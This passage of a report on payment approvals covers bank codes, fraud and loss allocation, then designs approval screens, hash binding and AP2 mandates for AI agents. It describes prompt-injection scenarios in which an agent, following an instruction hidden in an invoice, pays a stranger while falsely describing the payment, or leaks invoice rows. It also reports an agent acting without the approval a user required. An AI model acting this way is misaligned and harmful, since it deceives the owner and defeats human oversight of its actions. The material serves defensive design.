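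IBM reported a similar deception in which the malware offered training in the bank's "upgraded security system". As an exercise, customers made a transfer to a supposedly fictitious account and confirmed it with a real code, after the criminals assured them that no money would leave their accounts. They entered the criminals' account number themselves, so typing the payment details into a trusted device would not have protected them.

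Fraud by persuasion also works without malware, and it caused most of the losses from bank transfer fraud in 2024, according to official European figures. Persuasion might have grown even if codes had not been tied to the amount and payee, since it requires no technical skill and works on any bank's customers. The figures therefore don't prove that tying the codes this way caused criminals to change their methods.

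### What a better display can change

A clearer display does not help customers who copy the code without reading anything else. For them, the bank has to require a step that makes them use the payment details, such as typing them into the device.

A machine could also make the comparison. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer photograph the payment page with a phone, which would read the account number and compare it with the one in the bank's text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the phone read the details correctly 49 times, or 82%. They argued that a criminal would have to infect both the computer and the phone to defeat this check. That seems too optimistic, because malware on the computer alone could display the criminal's account number while the customer took the photograph. The phone would then report a match, and the customer would have to notice the change on the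 computer screen.

A better display can help most when customers look at the payee but do not recognise that it is wrong. The number 99301184 means little to someone who has paid Anna every month but has not memorised her account number. They would know at once that something was wrong if they saw "New payee, never paid before", or saw the account holder's name on a screen that malware could not alter. A crypto wallet could likewise label saved contacts and leave transfers of zero tokens out of the list from which users copy addresses.

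Customers who understand the payment but have been deceived about its purpose are harder to help. If the lie concerns the approval itself, as in the fake training, the bank's message can contradict it: "This is a real payment. 5,000 euros will leave your account." Some customers would presumably stop then, although the criminals can warn them in advance that the message is part of the exercise.

If the lie is about something else, such as an investment or a relative in trouble, nothing on the display would expose it. The customer knows that 5,000 euros will go to a stranger and believes there is a good reason. A delay before the money leaves, a call from the bank or a conversation with a friend is more likely to stop the payment than showing the same details in a larger font.

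### Who should bear the loss

According to Alzomai and colleagues, banks normally assume that customers are responsible for any payment they confirm with a code. There is a reasonable case for this, since only the customer knows that the 100 euros were meant for Anna. To the bank, a changed payment may look like an ordinary payment to a new recipient. If the bank has sent the correct details over a secure channel and the customer has confirmed them, the bank has done its part. Customers who could always get a refund would also have less reason to read the details.

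Alzomai and colleagues reply that this assumption is unreasonable if a significant proportion of users cannot do the check correctly. Kiljan and colleagues go further and call the user "an unnecessary critical factor and risk" in the process. They accept that some people miss a changed number through laziness, while others don't see it. After a theft, a bank would find it hard to tell which had happened.

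In the crypto industry, Trail of Bits similarly calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to cross-check transactions on several devices. This is the judgement of experienced auditors, not a measurement. The argument also makes less practical difference in crypto, where the owner usually bears the loss whatever the screen displayed.

The experiments support the critics on account numbers. If malware changes 1,000 payments and customers miss 21% of the changes, the check stops 790 thefts, so banks are right to use it. But about one person in five makes the mistake that the other 210 customers made, so it would be odd to call it gross negligence. The burden may also fall more heavily on older customers. Kiakolaie (2024), a bachelor's thesis on fake screens that cover a banking app, found that detection tended to fall with age.

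The case against the customer is stronger if the message showed 5,000 euros instead of 100. AlZomai and colleagues' rates are for changed account numbers, and people may well be better at noticing a wrong amount.

The bank can improve the check, because it decides whether its message contains a name or only a number, and how often it asks for confirmation. If customers bear the losses, the bank has less reason to spend money on a better message.

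A case in New Zealand shows how blame can be shared even when the customer has been careless. *Flaw in password resetting process contributed to customer's loss* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2024) describes a man, called James, who gave codes from his phone to a caller posing as a fraud investigator. James believed he was helping the bank catch thieves. He lost $42,000, of which the bank recovered $12,000. The bank refused to refund the rest because he had not taken reasonable care. The scheme found that the scammer had needed only James's customer number and a texted code to reset his banking password.

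The EU's planned refund for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank will not depend on whether the display was accurate.

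## Showing an agent's action from the raw parameters of its tool call

When an AI agent asks for permission to act, the easiest approval screen to build repeats the agent's own description of the action. Researchers have shown that such descriptions can misstate the action. It is safer for ordinary code outside the model to build the screen from the tool call that the software is about to execute. The screen should label the agent's description, if it appears, as unchecked.

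Ordinary code here means a conventional program, which always produces the same screen for the same call. It can display a line from an invoice without following any instructions in it, whereas a language model might follow them.

The code that shows the action to the user has to use the parameters that the tool will receive, which may differ from what the model wrote. *Tool Approvals*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit AI SDK, describes inputs that the software transforms before the user sees them. If the model writes "1840" and the software converts it to 184,000 cents, the code has to use the converted amount.

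### An invoice for 1,840 euros

Suppose the owner of a small company asks an agent to pay an invoice of 1,840 euros from Lindner Office, an imaginary furniture supplier. The agent reads the invoice and makes this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee_id": "pay_8f41c07e",
    "amount": 184000,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reference": "LO-2207"
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The amount is in cents. The "payee_id" is a label under which the company's bank has stored a name and an account number.

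The agent also writes a description for the owner: "I'm paying Lindner Office's invoice LO-2207 for 1,840 euros, as you asked." The description is false. The label belongs to M. Keller, a stranger whom the agent added as a payee a few minutes earlier because of an instruction hidden in the invoice.

A poor approval screen would pass the description on:

```
Allow this action?

Pay Lindner Office's invoice LO-2207, 1,840 euros

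[Deny]   [Allow]
```

The owner expects exactly this payment and has no reason to refuse. A good screen would look more like this:

```
Pay 1,840.00 EUR to M. KELLER?

Account     DE00 9999 0000 7330 5518 40
            New payee, added by the agent today at 10:42
Pay from    Company account (default)
When        Immediately, cannot be recalled (default)
Reference   LO-2207
Tool        create_payment, from your bank   [all parameters]

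You asked   "Please pay the attached invoice from
            Lindner Office, 1,840 euros."

Unchecked text from the agent:
"I'm paying Lindner Office's invoice LO-2207 for
1,840 euros, as you asked."

[Deny]   [Approve]
```

Now the owner can see that the money would go to M. Keller instead of Lindner Office. The code copied the request from the owner's message, so the agent could not reword it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend quoting the user's original instruction so that people can judge the action against what they asked for without relying on memory. The line about recalling the payment matters too, because software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, cared about whether they could undo an action as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

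A designer could reasonably leave out the agent's description of the action. The description might explain an unusual parameter, but it also repeats the name the owner hopes to see.

### Identifiers, defaults and batches

A screen that only copied the tool call would display "pay_8f41c07e", which means nothing to the owner. The bank should supply the name and account number because it keeps the record. If the approval software got these details from the agent instead, they would be another unchecked description.

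Even the bank's record may contain text the agent wrote. When the agent added M. Keller, it could have entered "Lindner Office" as a nickname for the account, so the screen should show the account holder's name as the bank knows it and mark any nickname as a nickname.

An identifier in a tool call can refer to data that the parameters don't include. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a shopping cart for which the agent has only the identifier "bsk_a1b2c3", while the shop's server stores the contents. If the agent asked to pay for that basket, a screen showing every parameter would not tell the user what they were buying. The server has to supply the contents before the user decides. The approval system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves a single record containing the tool's name, its parameters and the things its identifiers refer to, and resumes from that record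 once someone approves.

The tool call for the invoice also leaves out which account to pay from and when to pay. The bank fills in its defaults, so the screen has to display them.

VS Code's *Language Model Tool API*, a guide for people who write extensions to Microsoft's code editor, includes a sample tool whose confirmation message can leave out a default. The tool counts the open tabs in a group of tabs. If the agent specifies a group, the message includes its number. If not, the message is only "Count the number of open tabs?", and the tool counts those in whichever group is active. The omission matters little here, but a payment tool that left out its default in the same way would not show the owner which account the money was coming from.

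The tool's published definition lists the default as group 0, but the code uses the active group. Approval software that looked up the default in the definition would therefore show the wrong default. A default is reliable only if it comes from the code that will apply it.

Text parameters can contain invisible characters, or letters that look the same as those of another alphabet. The code should replace invisible characters with visible marks and warn the user when a name mixes alphabets. If a value is too long to fit, the screen should show how much is missing and let the user open the rest.

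Suppose the agent pays 12 invoices with one call. A screen that showed only the total would hide a changed payee, as chipTAN's did for collective transfers. The owner must be able to view each payment. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), a set of guidelines from Amazon Web Services, covers a similar case, in which an agent requests several tools at once. The dialog shows one tool at a time, and the user can page through them and approve or skip each one.

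Few owners will study all 12 payments with equal care, so the code could list unusual ones first. If the company has paid every payee before except M. Keller, the owner should see the payment to M. Keller first.

### When Cursor hid the parameters

Model Context Protocol recommends that software connecting models to tools "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server" to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The November 2024 version already included this advice (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The standard does not require developers to follow it, and leaves the design of the screen to them.

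In July 2026, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, complained that its approval prompts no longer showed the arguments of a tool call. In the forum thread *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, they described a prompt that showed only the tool's name and buttons to run or skip it. One user had tools that could move and delete files. Another wanted to read a database command before allowing it, but could open the details only after it had run. Cursor's documentation still described an arrow that users could click to see the arguments, but the arrow was missing from the prompt.

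A Cursor representative confirmed that a recent change had removed the arguments. The representative advised that, until the company restored them, users should not let risky tools run automatically and should ask the agent to state the exact file paths and arguments before it called the tool. A reply in a second thread, *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, gave the same advice for database commands.

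Asking the agent would catch some honest mistakes, such as a wrong folder, but it would not protect the user if an attacker had influenced the agent. The user would in effect be reading a more detailed version of the poor screen from the invoice example.

The representative admitted that this was a stopgap. Another suggestion, to limit the server to read-only access where possible, was better because it protects the data whatever the agent writes. One user reported that a test version built on 7 August had fixed the problem after what they called a month of chaos.

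Developers who build their own approval screens can easily make the same omission. In one sample in AI SDK's documentation, the screen for approving a shell command shows an Approve button, a Deny button and the reason for the request, if there is one, but not the command itself. The sample illustrates how an approval travels through the software, but a developer who copied it unchanged would ship a screen that asks users to approve commands without showing them.

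### Raw data, templates and a second model

A renderer is the component that turns a tool call into something a person can read. It can display the raw data, fill in a template written for that tool, or use a second model to summarize the call. The table shows the invoice rendered each way.

| Renderer | What the owner might see | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | create_payment, pay_8f41c07e, 184000, EUR, LO-2207 | The software that displays the call |
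| Template for the tool | Pay 1,840.00 EUR to M. Keller, a new payee | The display software, the template's author and the bank that supplies the name |
| Summary by a second model | "Pays a furniture invoice to a new recipient" | The display software and the model's reading of the call |

Raw data requires the least trust from users but the most knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a setting in which users can open the full contents of every tool call and must, by default, confirm any call that could change something. OpenAI intends it for developers, who can be expected to recognise an amount in cents. The owner of a small company might misread 184000 cents as 184,000 euros and wonder why the agent wants to pay so much.

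Hossain and colleagues measured how much seeing the raw arguments helps. They showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Another 20, who also saw the raw arguments, approved 43.3%. This second group took longer, with a median of 23 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved almost as many of the harmless requests as the first.

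With so few people in each group, some of that difference could be chance. The arguments also could not reveal most of the dangers, because in two-thirds of the unsafe requests the problem was something the agent had done earlier. Still, a screen on which people approve four in ten unsafe requests is too unreliable to be the main safeguard for a company's bank account.

Like a descriptor for a smart contract, a template for a tool specifies in advance how to label and format each parameter, and ordinary code fills in the values. In VS Code, a tool's developer can write a confirmation message that includes the parameters. Otherwise, the editor displays a generic dialog.

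The user then has to trust the template's author. That is reasonable if the bank wrote the template for "create_payment", since the bank will carry out the payment anyway. It is less reasonable if the tool comes from an unknown server. MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, for example that a tool only reads data, but the protocol's maintainers warned on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that a server can call a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. ChatGPT's developer mode uses that hint to decide which calls need confirmation, so a false hint could presumably keep the approval screen from appearing.

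A dishonest server can also gain from what the agent sends it. For example, a spelling checker's template might display "Check the spelling of this document". If the agent included the company's bank statements in the text, the raw parameters would show them but the template would not. The approval software should therefore provide a way to open the full parameters behind any outside author's template, and the author should not be able to remove it.

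A second model can summarize the call without anything written in advance, so this works for tools that have no template. The summary might also include something a template never would, such as that M. Keller's name is not on the invoice. But the user has to trust that the second model has interpreted the call correctly. The parameters may contain an attacker's instructions, and the second model may follow them, just as the first one did. It may also leave out the detail that matters. One Cursor user wanted to read a document before the agent created it, but saw only an automatic reviewer's summary that described this as an operation with a side effect.

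Companies already use second models to decide which actions need a person's approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to rely on a model that users had little control over. In one test, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. They concluded that a model sometimes reviewed such requests without notifying the user. The email was only a draft, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will assume that Claude hasn't acted unless it has asked.

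In a talk at a security conference, Vajha (2026) warned that a user may approve a clean summary while missing the full parameters, and promised a checklist that included what should never depend on a model's summary alone. The payee and amount of a payment surely belong on that list. For the invoice, the best screen would show the bank's template, with the raw parameters one click away. A second model could add a warning to that screen, but it should not be able to remove a line or skip the screen.

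### Harm that builds up over several steps

An accurate display of one tool call can still leave out what makes the call dangerous. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are correct, but the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

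The same is true of the M. Keller payment. It looks suspicious on the good screen partly because of the line "added by the agent today at 10:42", which is not in the tool call. The code can display that line only if something other than the agent has recorded the earlier steps.

Hossain and colleagues built such a recorder and tested two ways of showing its contents. One group saw the user's original restriction and a full chronological log, and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the same facts arranged around the result of the action, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" above the buttons. This group approved 24.2% and decided slightly faster. The estimated difference ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more, so there is weaker support for arranging the facts this way than for providing them at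 all.

Hossain and colleagues call the summary sentence "a new point of trust", even though a rule-based program rather than a model produces it from recorded events. In a separate test of 120 cases in which the agent was about to break a restriction, the program detected 107, missed 7 and gave no definite result for 6. It did worse when parts of the record were missing. A user who had learned to rely on the summary might approve a missed case more readily than with no summary. They therefore link each sentence to the events behind it, and propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong.

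### Weng's "consent integrity"

Weng gives the name "consent integrity" to the property that an agent's approval screen should have, and defines it by four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering:** a trusted program outside the agent works out what to display from the action itself.
2. **Faithfulness:** the display includes the facts that matter for security, even when the action is in an encoded form.
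3. **Trusted path:** the agent cannot draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer it.
4. **Binding:** approval of one action does not allow any other action to run.

Weng concedes that no program can be completely faithful, because none can decode every action. Some commands, for example, start a compiled program whose contents are unreadable. When the decoder cannot classify an action, Weng requires the screen to flag it as "uninspectable" or high-risk. The person may then see "I cannot fully explain this action", but never a description that makes a dangerous action look safe.

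Weng built a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. It decodes shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and handle files. It also reads any script that a command runs and tracks which files the agent has written or downloaded. It then produces the text for the approval screen and checks that the approved action is the one that runs.

The rest of the prototype depends on two parts that Weng assumed but did not build: a barrier that forces every action of the agent through the program, and a screen that the agent cannot touch. Without the barrier, an agent could act by another route and no approval screen would appear. Weng also did not test the prototype with commercial agents or with people.

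Weng did test the decoding on two public collections of commands. The prototype did not flag 10.0% of the 1,330 commands drawn from a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs. In the other collection, which contains 28,798 examples of ordinary use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable.

Both results depend largely on the prototype's list of trusted programs. A longer list would mean fewer interruptions, but more abuses would pass, since people can misuse trusted programs too. Weng argues that a program that examines only the command can adjust this tradeoff but not avoid it.

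The prototype flagged 90% of the abusive commands, but it identified a specific danger in only 30% (405). It marked the other 60% (792) as uninspectable, a label it gave to a larger share of ordinary commands. The two collections cover different programs, so the comparison is rough. Still, a person who saw the label on most ordinary commands would learn as little from it as crypto owners learn from the standard warning about blind signing.

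Weng acknowledges the limits of these results. The prototype caught all 22 attacks in a smaller set, but Weng wrote both the attacks and the program. An earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test cases but missed common abuses. On the public catalogue, additional checks have since reduced the share that passed from 15.0% to 10.0%, and Weng expects to have to keep adding them.

### Comparing agents with crypto wallets

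Weng claims that agents differ from hardware wallets in two ways. A hardware wallet displays the transaction on a secure device even if an attacker controls the computer, but when an attacker controls an agent, that same agent writes the description of the action. Weng also argues that a person can understand a wallet's data after light decoding, while an agent's actions need far more.

In the Bybit theft, too, the attackers controlled the renderer, which was the page where the signers read the transaction. An agent that describes a payment to Lindner Office while paying M. Keller is just as unreliable a source. Weng's remedy is to move the rendering to a component the attacker does not control, and hardware wallets have screens for the same reason.

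Bybit's thieves needed about two weeks to alter the page, but an agent may write a false description after reading one sentence that an attacker put in an invoice. Bybit's signers also had separate devices, while an agent's user often has only the screen of the computer running the agent.

The claim about light decoding fits a simple transfer of ether, but little else in the crypto record. Even a payment of 100 USDC takes several steps to decode. Castillo and colleagues developed descriptors because most data that people sign cannot be displayed correctly on its own.

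An ordinary tool call is easier to read than such data. Its parameters have names such as "amount" and "currency", and in the invoice example, only the cents, the payee and the defaults needed clarifying. A template for a payment tool is therefore easier to write than a descriptor for a crypto exchange.

### Shell commands and other open-ended tools

What does set agents apart is that some of their tools can do almost anything. Michael and Roesner describe agents as having "an arbitrary range of actions". Many coding agents, for instance, can run any shell command. Suppose the agent paid the invoice this way:

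```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "python3 pay_invoices.py --month november"
  }
}
```

Even if a template displays this command in full, including every default and hidden character, the owner still won't know who will receive the money. The payee and the amount may be in the script, in a file the script reads, or on a website it contacts. A decoder like Weng's could read the script and warn that it uses the network, but it could not always identify the payee.

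A smart contract has a limited set of functions to describe, and a wallet can simulate a call before the owner signs. But a shell command can combine any programs on the computer, and those programs can read files and websites that change at any moment, so nobody can write a template that lists all its possible effects.

A trial run is less useful for the same reason. If the agent's software ran the payment script in an isolated copy of the computer, without network access, the script would probably fail before it reached the bank. With network access, the trial might make the payment.

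For such commands, an accurate approval screen would show the command, any dangers the code recognised, and a notice that the other effects cannot be listed. The owner should not have to see that screen to pay an invoice. A developer can give the agent the "create_payment" tool and make the bank password inaccessible from the shell, so that the agent can move money only through a call that a template can display.

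The agent may still need the shell for other work. When a developer needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. If the sandbox contains no private files and cannot connect to the bank, a command the owner misunderstood can do much less harm.

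## Binding an approval to one action, and approving limits in advance

Suppose the owner refuses to pay M. Keller, and the agent then proposes a payment to the real Lindner Office. The screen is accurate and the owner presses Approve. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions could still change the payee afterward or use the one approval to pay twice. To prevent this, the approval must be valid only for that payment.

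### How to bind an approval to a tool call

The approval software and the service that makes the payment can do this in six steps:

1. The approval software writes the tool call in a standard form.
2. It hashes the result.
3. When the owner approves, it records the hash with an approval number and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes later.
4. The agent sends the call and the approval number to the payment service.
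5. The payment service writes the call it received in the same standard form and hashes it.
6. It pays only if the hashes match, the approval has not expired and nobody has used it before. It marks the approval as used before it pays, so that two copies of the call arriving together cannot both succeed.

The standard form matters because two programs can write the same call differently. One might put the currency before the amount or add a space, and the hash would change although the payment had not. A common solution is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers in one fixed way. The payment to Lindner Office becomes:

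```
{"arguments":{"amount":184000,"currency":"EUR","payee_id":"pay_2b90d513","reference":"LO-2207"},"name":"create_payment"}
```

UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a standard for shopping through AI agents, requires JCS for records of a user's consent. These records pass through several companies' systems, which may rewrite them, and someone may need to verify them months later. The standard does not require JCS for ordinary requests, because the recipient checks those immediately and in the form received.

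If the agent replaces "pay_2b90d513" with M. Keller's label, the hash changes and the payment service rejects the call. If the agent sends the approved call twice, the hash matches both times, but the service rejects the second call because the approval has been used.

The hash should also cover details that the call leaves out. Otherwise, an agent that can edit the bank's record for "pay_2b90d513" after the approval could send the money to a different account without changing the hash. The approval software should add the account number the owner saw, and defaults such as the account to pay from, before it computes the hash. The payment service must add the current values of the same details when it recomputes the hash.

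An agent that could write to the list of approvals could approve its own payments. The approval software has to either prevent the agent from changing the list or sign each entry with a key the agent cannot use.

### Why the executing service has to make the check

Because the payment service acts last, it can compare the hashes and detect a change wherever it happened. A developer might find it easier to compare them in the agent's own software, just before it sends the call, but an attacker who controlled that software could skip the comparison or change the call afterwards.

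Weng tested binding with three swaps, in which an agent got approval for one action and then attempted another. The prototype refused all three. Weng presents this as a demonstration that the method is correct, not as a finding about real agents, and warns that the method fails if the agent can bypass the check. For example, an agent with the bank password and a web browser can make a payment without using "create_payment".

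Many existing tools cannot check approvals. A developer can put a small program in front of such a tool to compare the hashes, and give the tool's password only to that program, so the agent can use the tool only through that program.

Even a check in the right place covers only what went into the hash. If the owner approves the command "python3 pay_invoices.py --month november", the agent can rewrite the script afterwards without changing the command. Including a hash of the script would prevent that, but it wouldn't cover account numbers that the script gets from a website when it runs. An email attachment can also change after approval if the tool call contains only its file name. The approval software can solve this by saving a copy of the file when the owner approves the email and sending that copy.

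Prices can change too. A call to pay for the shopping basket "bsk_a1b2c3" does not contain a price, so its hash stays the same even if the shop raises the total from 100 euros to 120. Either the approval has to include a maximum price, or the shop has to commit to a price before the user approves. The Agent Payments Protocol allows both.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

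- **Shopping agent:** finds the product, fills the basket and completes the purchase.
- **Merchant:** sells the product and signs a record of the basket.
- **Credential provider:** supplies the means of payment. A digital wallet can play this role.
- **Merchant payment processor:** processes the payment for the merchant.
- **Trusted surface:** shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent.

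One company may play several of these roles. The trusted surface is the only role that must not use a language model, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection and so treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker.

The trusted surface can be a bank's app, a web browser, a phone's operating system or a separate part of the shopping agent's own app. Some protect the user better than others. A confirmation window in the agent's app can reveal that the model has followed an instruction hidden in a web page, but only a screen on a second device protects against malware on the first.

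The user consents through mandates, which are signed records of what the agent may buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A "closed" mandate applies to one finished basket, while an "open" mandate sets limits within which the agent can shop later. The 2025 version called the user's advance instructions an "intent mandate" and the approval of a finished basket a "cart mandate".

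AP2 offers two ways to sign a mandate. The user's wallet can sign with a key linked to a credential from a bank or another issuer that the merchant trusts. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after the user consents on its trusted surface, in which case the signature is the company's assurance that the user agreed.

### Approving an exact basket

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9, for $199. If the user is present to approve the basket, the purchase goes like this:

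1. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs a record of the item, the price and the total.
2. The agent chooses a card from the credential provider and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card in this purchase.
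5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket and passes the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this basket, and takes the payment.

The merchant and the processor then sign receipts. If the merchant raises the price to $220 after the user approves, the signed record no longer matches the basket and the merchant must refuse the mandate. This is the same check as for a tool call, except that the merchant has fixed the price in advance.

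The credential provider receives the hash of the basket but does not need to see the goods. It could otherwise work out what the user bought by hashing likely baskets, so the specification requires a type of signature that contains random data. UCP notes that another part of AP2's documentation would accept other sources of randomness, and that the designers have not yet resolved the difference.

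The trusted surface has to display the same data that it signs. In one of the documentation's sample requests, the agent sends a wallet the text for the confirmation screen in one block of data and the mandates in another. An agent following an attacker's instructions could put "$150 to Generic Merchant" in the first block and something else in the second. The specification makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandates, so a careful wallet would build its screen from the mandates or refuse the request if the text didn't match them.

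### Approving limits and leaving

Now suppose the user wants the same sneakers but will not be available when the agent finds them:

1. The user asks the agent to buy the sneakers within the next hour for no more than $200.
2. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these sneakers from one merchant, and the payment mandate allows up to $200 to that merchant. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
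3. The trusted surface displays the limits, the user confirms them, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates. The user leaves.
4. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of it for $199.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates for this basket with its own private key. Each contains a hash that ties it to the open mandate the user approved.
6. The other companies receive the closed mandates together with the open ones, and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

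The table compares the checks in the two versions of the purchase. In the table, "the user's signature" includes a signature that the agent's provider makes on the user's behalf.

| Who checks | If the user approves the basket | If the user approves limits |
|---|---|---|
| User | The sneakers, the price, the merchant and the card | The limits only |
| Credential provider | The user's signature on the payment | The user's signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the payment, and whether the amount and payee are within the limits |
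| Merchant | The user's signature on the basket, and whether the basket has changed | The user's signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the basket, whether the basket has changed, and whether the item, quantity and merchant are within the limits |
| Payment processor | Whether the payment mandate belongs to this basket | The same, and whether it belongs to the limits the user signed |

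If a company does not recognise a type of limit, it must assume the purchase breaks that limit. A merchant can also bring the user back to approve the basket directly. These rules are cautious, but the second version of the purchase still has weaknesses that the first does not.

Only the merchant checks the limits on the goods, because the payment companies may not see the basket. But the merchant earns money from the sale, and a dishonest one could accept a basket that broke those limits. The payment would still go through if the amount and the payee were allowed, and the user would have to dispute it afterwards.

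The merchant also identifies each item by its ID, not its title. In the sample, the ID of the sneakers includes the size, but the title in the open mandate is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". An agent could pair this title with the ID of a size 6, or of a different product, and a user who saw only the title on the trusted surface would see nothing wrong. When the user approves a finished basket, the title comes from the merchant's signed record. For an open mandate, the trusted surface would have to look up the ID with the merchant to check the title.

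The agent might also buy the sneakers twice, since each purchase of $199 is within the limits. The specification forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has received a signed refusal of the previous attempt, but this rule applies to the agent's own software. The specification allows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor to reject a second purchase but does not require them to. The designers suggest that the signing key should be controlled by ordinary code in the agent's software that the language model cannot influence. That helps against prompt injection but not against malicious software. If a mandate is meant for a single purchase, it would be safer to require the credential provider to reject a second one.

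### Comparing the mandates with the EU rule

The purchase with an exact basket closely resembles dynamic linking. The closed payment mandate contains the amount and payee, and changing either makes the signature invalid. The mandate also covers the goods, which EU law does not require. If someone replaced the size 9 with a size 6 at the same price, the amount and payee would stay the same, but the hash of the basket would change.

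This does not mean AP2 satisfies the law by itself. The EU rule applies to the customer's bank, which has to authenticate the customer and protect what the customer sees. A mandate signed by the agent's provider would leave both tasks to another company. AP2 lets the bank ask for its own confirmation through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, so the bank could still do the authentication the law requires.

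When the user approves limits, they do not know the final amount. That alone may not be a problem, because EU law already lets a customer approve a maximum for a hotel booking. The payee is known in the sneaker example, but an open mandate can list several merchants, and then the user has not agreed to a specific payee. The agent's closed mandate later names the payee, but it proves only what the agent chose. It would be difficult to argue that the payer was "aware" of a payee the agent selected while the payer was asleep.

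A user approving limits also has to imagine every purchase the limits would allow, including the worst, whereas a user approving a finished basket can compare each detail with what they want. For example, AP2 lets a user authorise repeated payments of up to $200 a month for 12 months, which allows up to $2,400 in total unless the user also sets a lower total budget. A good trusted surface would display the $2,400, because many people would notice only the $200.

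The experiments on altered account numbers did not test whether people understand limits. People may check limits more carefully, since they can study one set without hurrying instead of confirming a dozen payments in a row. But a mistake in a limit can affect every purchase made under it.

Software can misread limits as well. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, and the sneaker example expresses $200 as 20000, but a short example elsewhere gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If the trusted surface read 20000 as cents and the credential provider read it as dollars, the user would approve $200 and the provider would allow $20,000.

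### Regulators and the FIDO Alliance in 2026

The British authorities have asked whether their payment rules suit AI agents but have not yet decided. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. In July the government consulted on whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating (*Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, 2026). It had already committed to start revoking its detailed rules on strong customer authentication so that the regulator could write rules that focus more on outcomes.

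The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new British rules on consent, arguing that strong customer authentication was designed for payments that people start themselves. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, sees no legal bar in the EU to the idea of agentic payments and says legislators or supervisors may issue specific guidance in time. Until then, banks have to decide for themselves how to apply Article 5 to agents.

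The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops standards for logging in, including passkeys, which replace passwords. In April 2026, it announced that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The work starts from AP2, which the alliance's members may still change, and from Verifiable Intent, a system that Mastercard developed with Google to record what a user has authorised. A second group, whose chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents.

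In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, sets out three requirements: an agent must have an identity that others can verify, it must act within limits set by a person, and that person must be able to withdraw its authority at any time. AP2 does the most to meet the requirement for limits. For withdrawal, it recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, and that mandates expire as soon as is practical. A user who no longer trusts the agent would have to cancel the mandate through that same agent or wait for it to expire, so the credential provider would be a better place for a cancel button.

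EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer authorised. According to McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026), FIDO and a European project, WE BUILD, see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for purchases by agents.

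### Purchases that meet the limits but not the user's wishes

One of AP2's examples shows how hard it is to express a wish as limits. A user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The specification has limits for the price, the merchant and the items, but not for "close to the main stage". Developers can define new types of limit, but merchants would have to support them. The user could instead list acceptable seats, if the merchant had published the seat IDs before the sale.

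Suppose a user signs limits that specify only "two tickets to this concert, up to $1,000", and the agent buys two seats at the back for $990. The signatures are valid, the price is below the maximum, and the merchant and the payment companies have no reason to refuse. The user consented to the limits, but the user's signature does not show that they wanted those seats.

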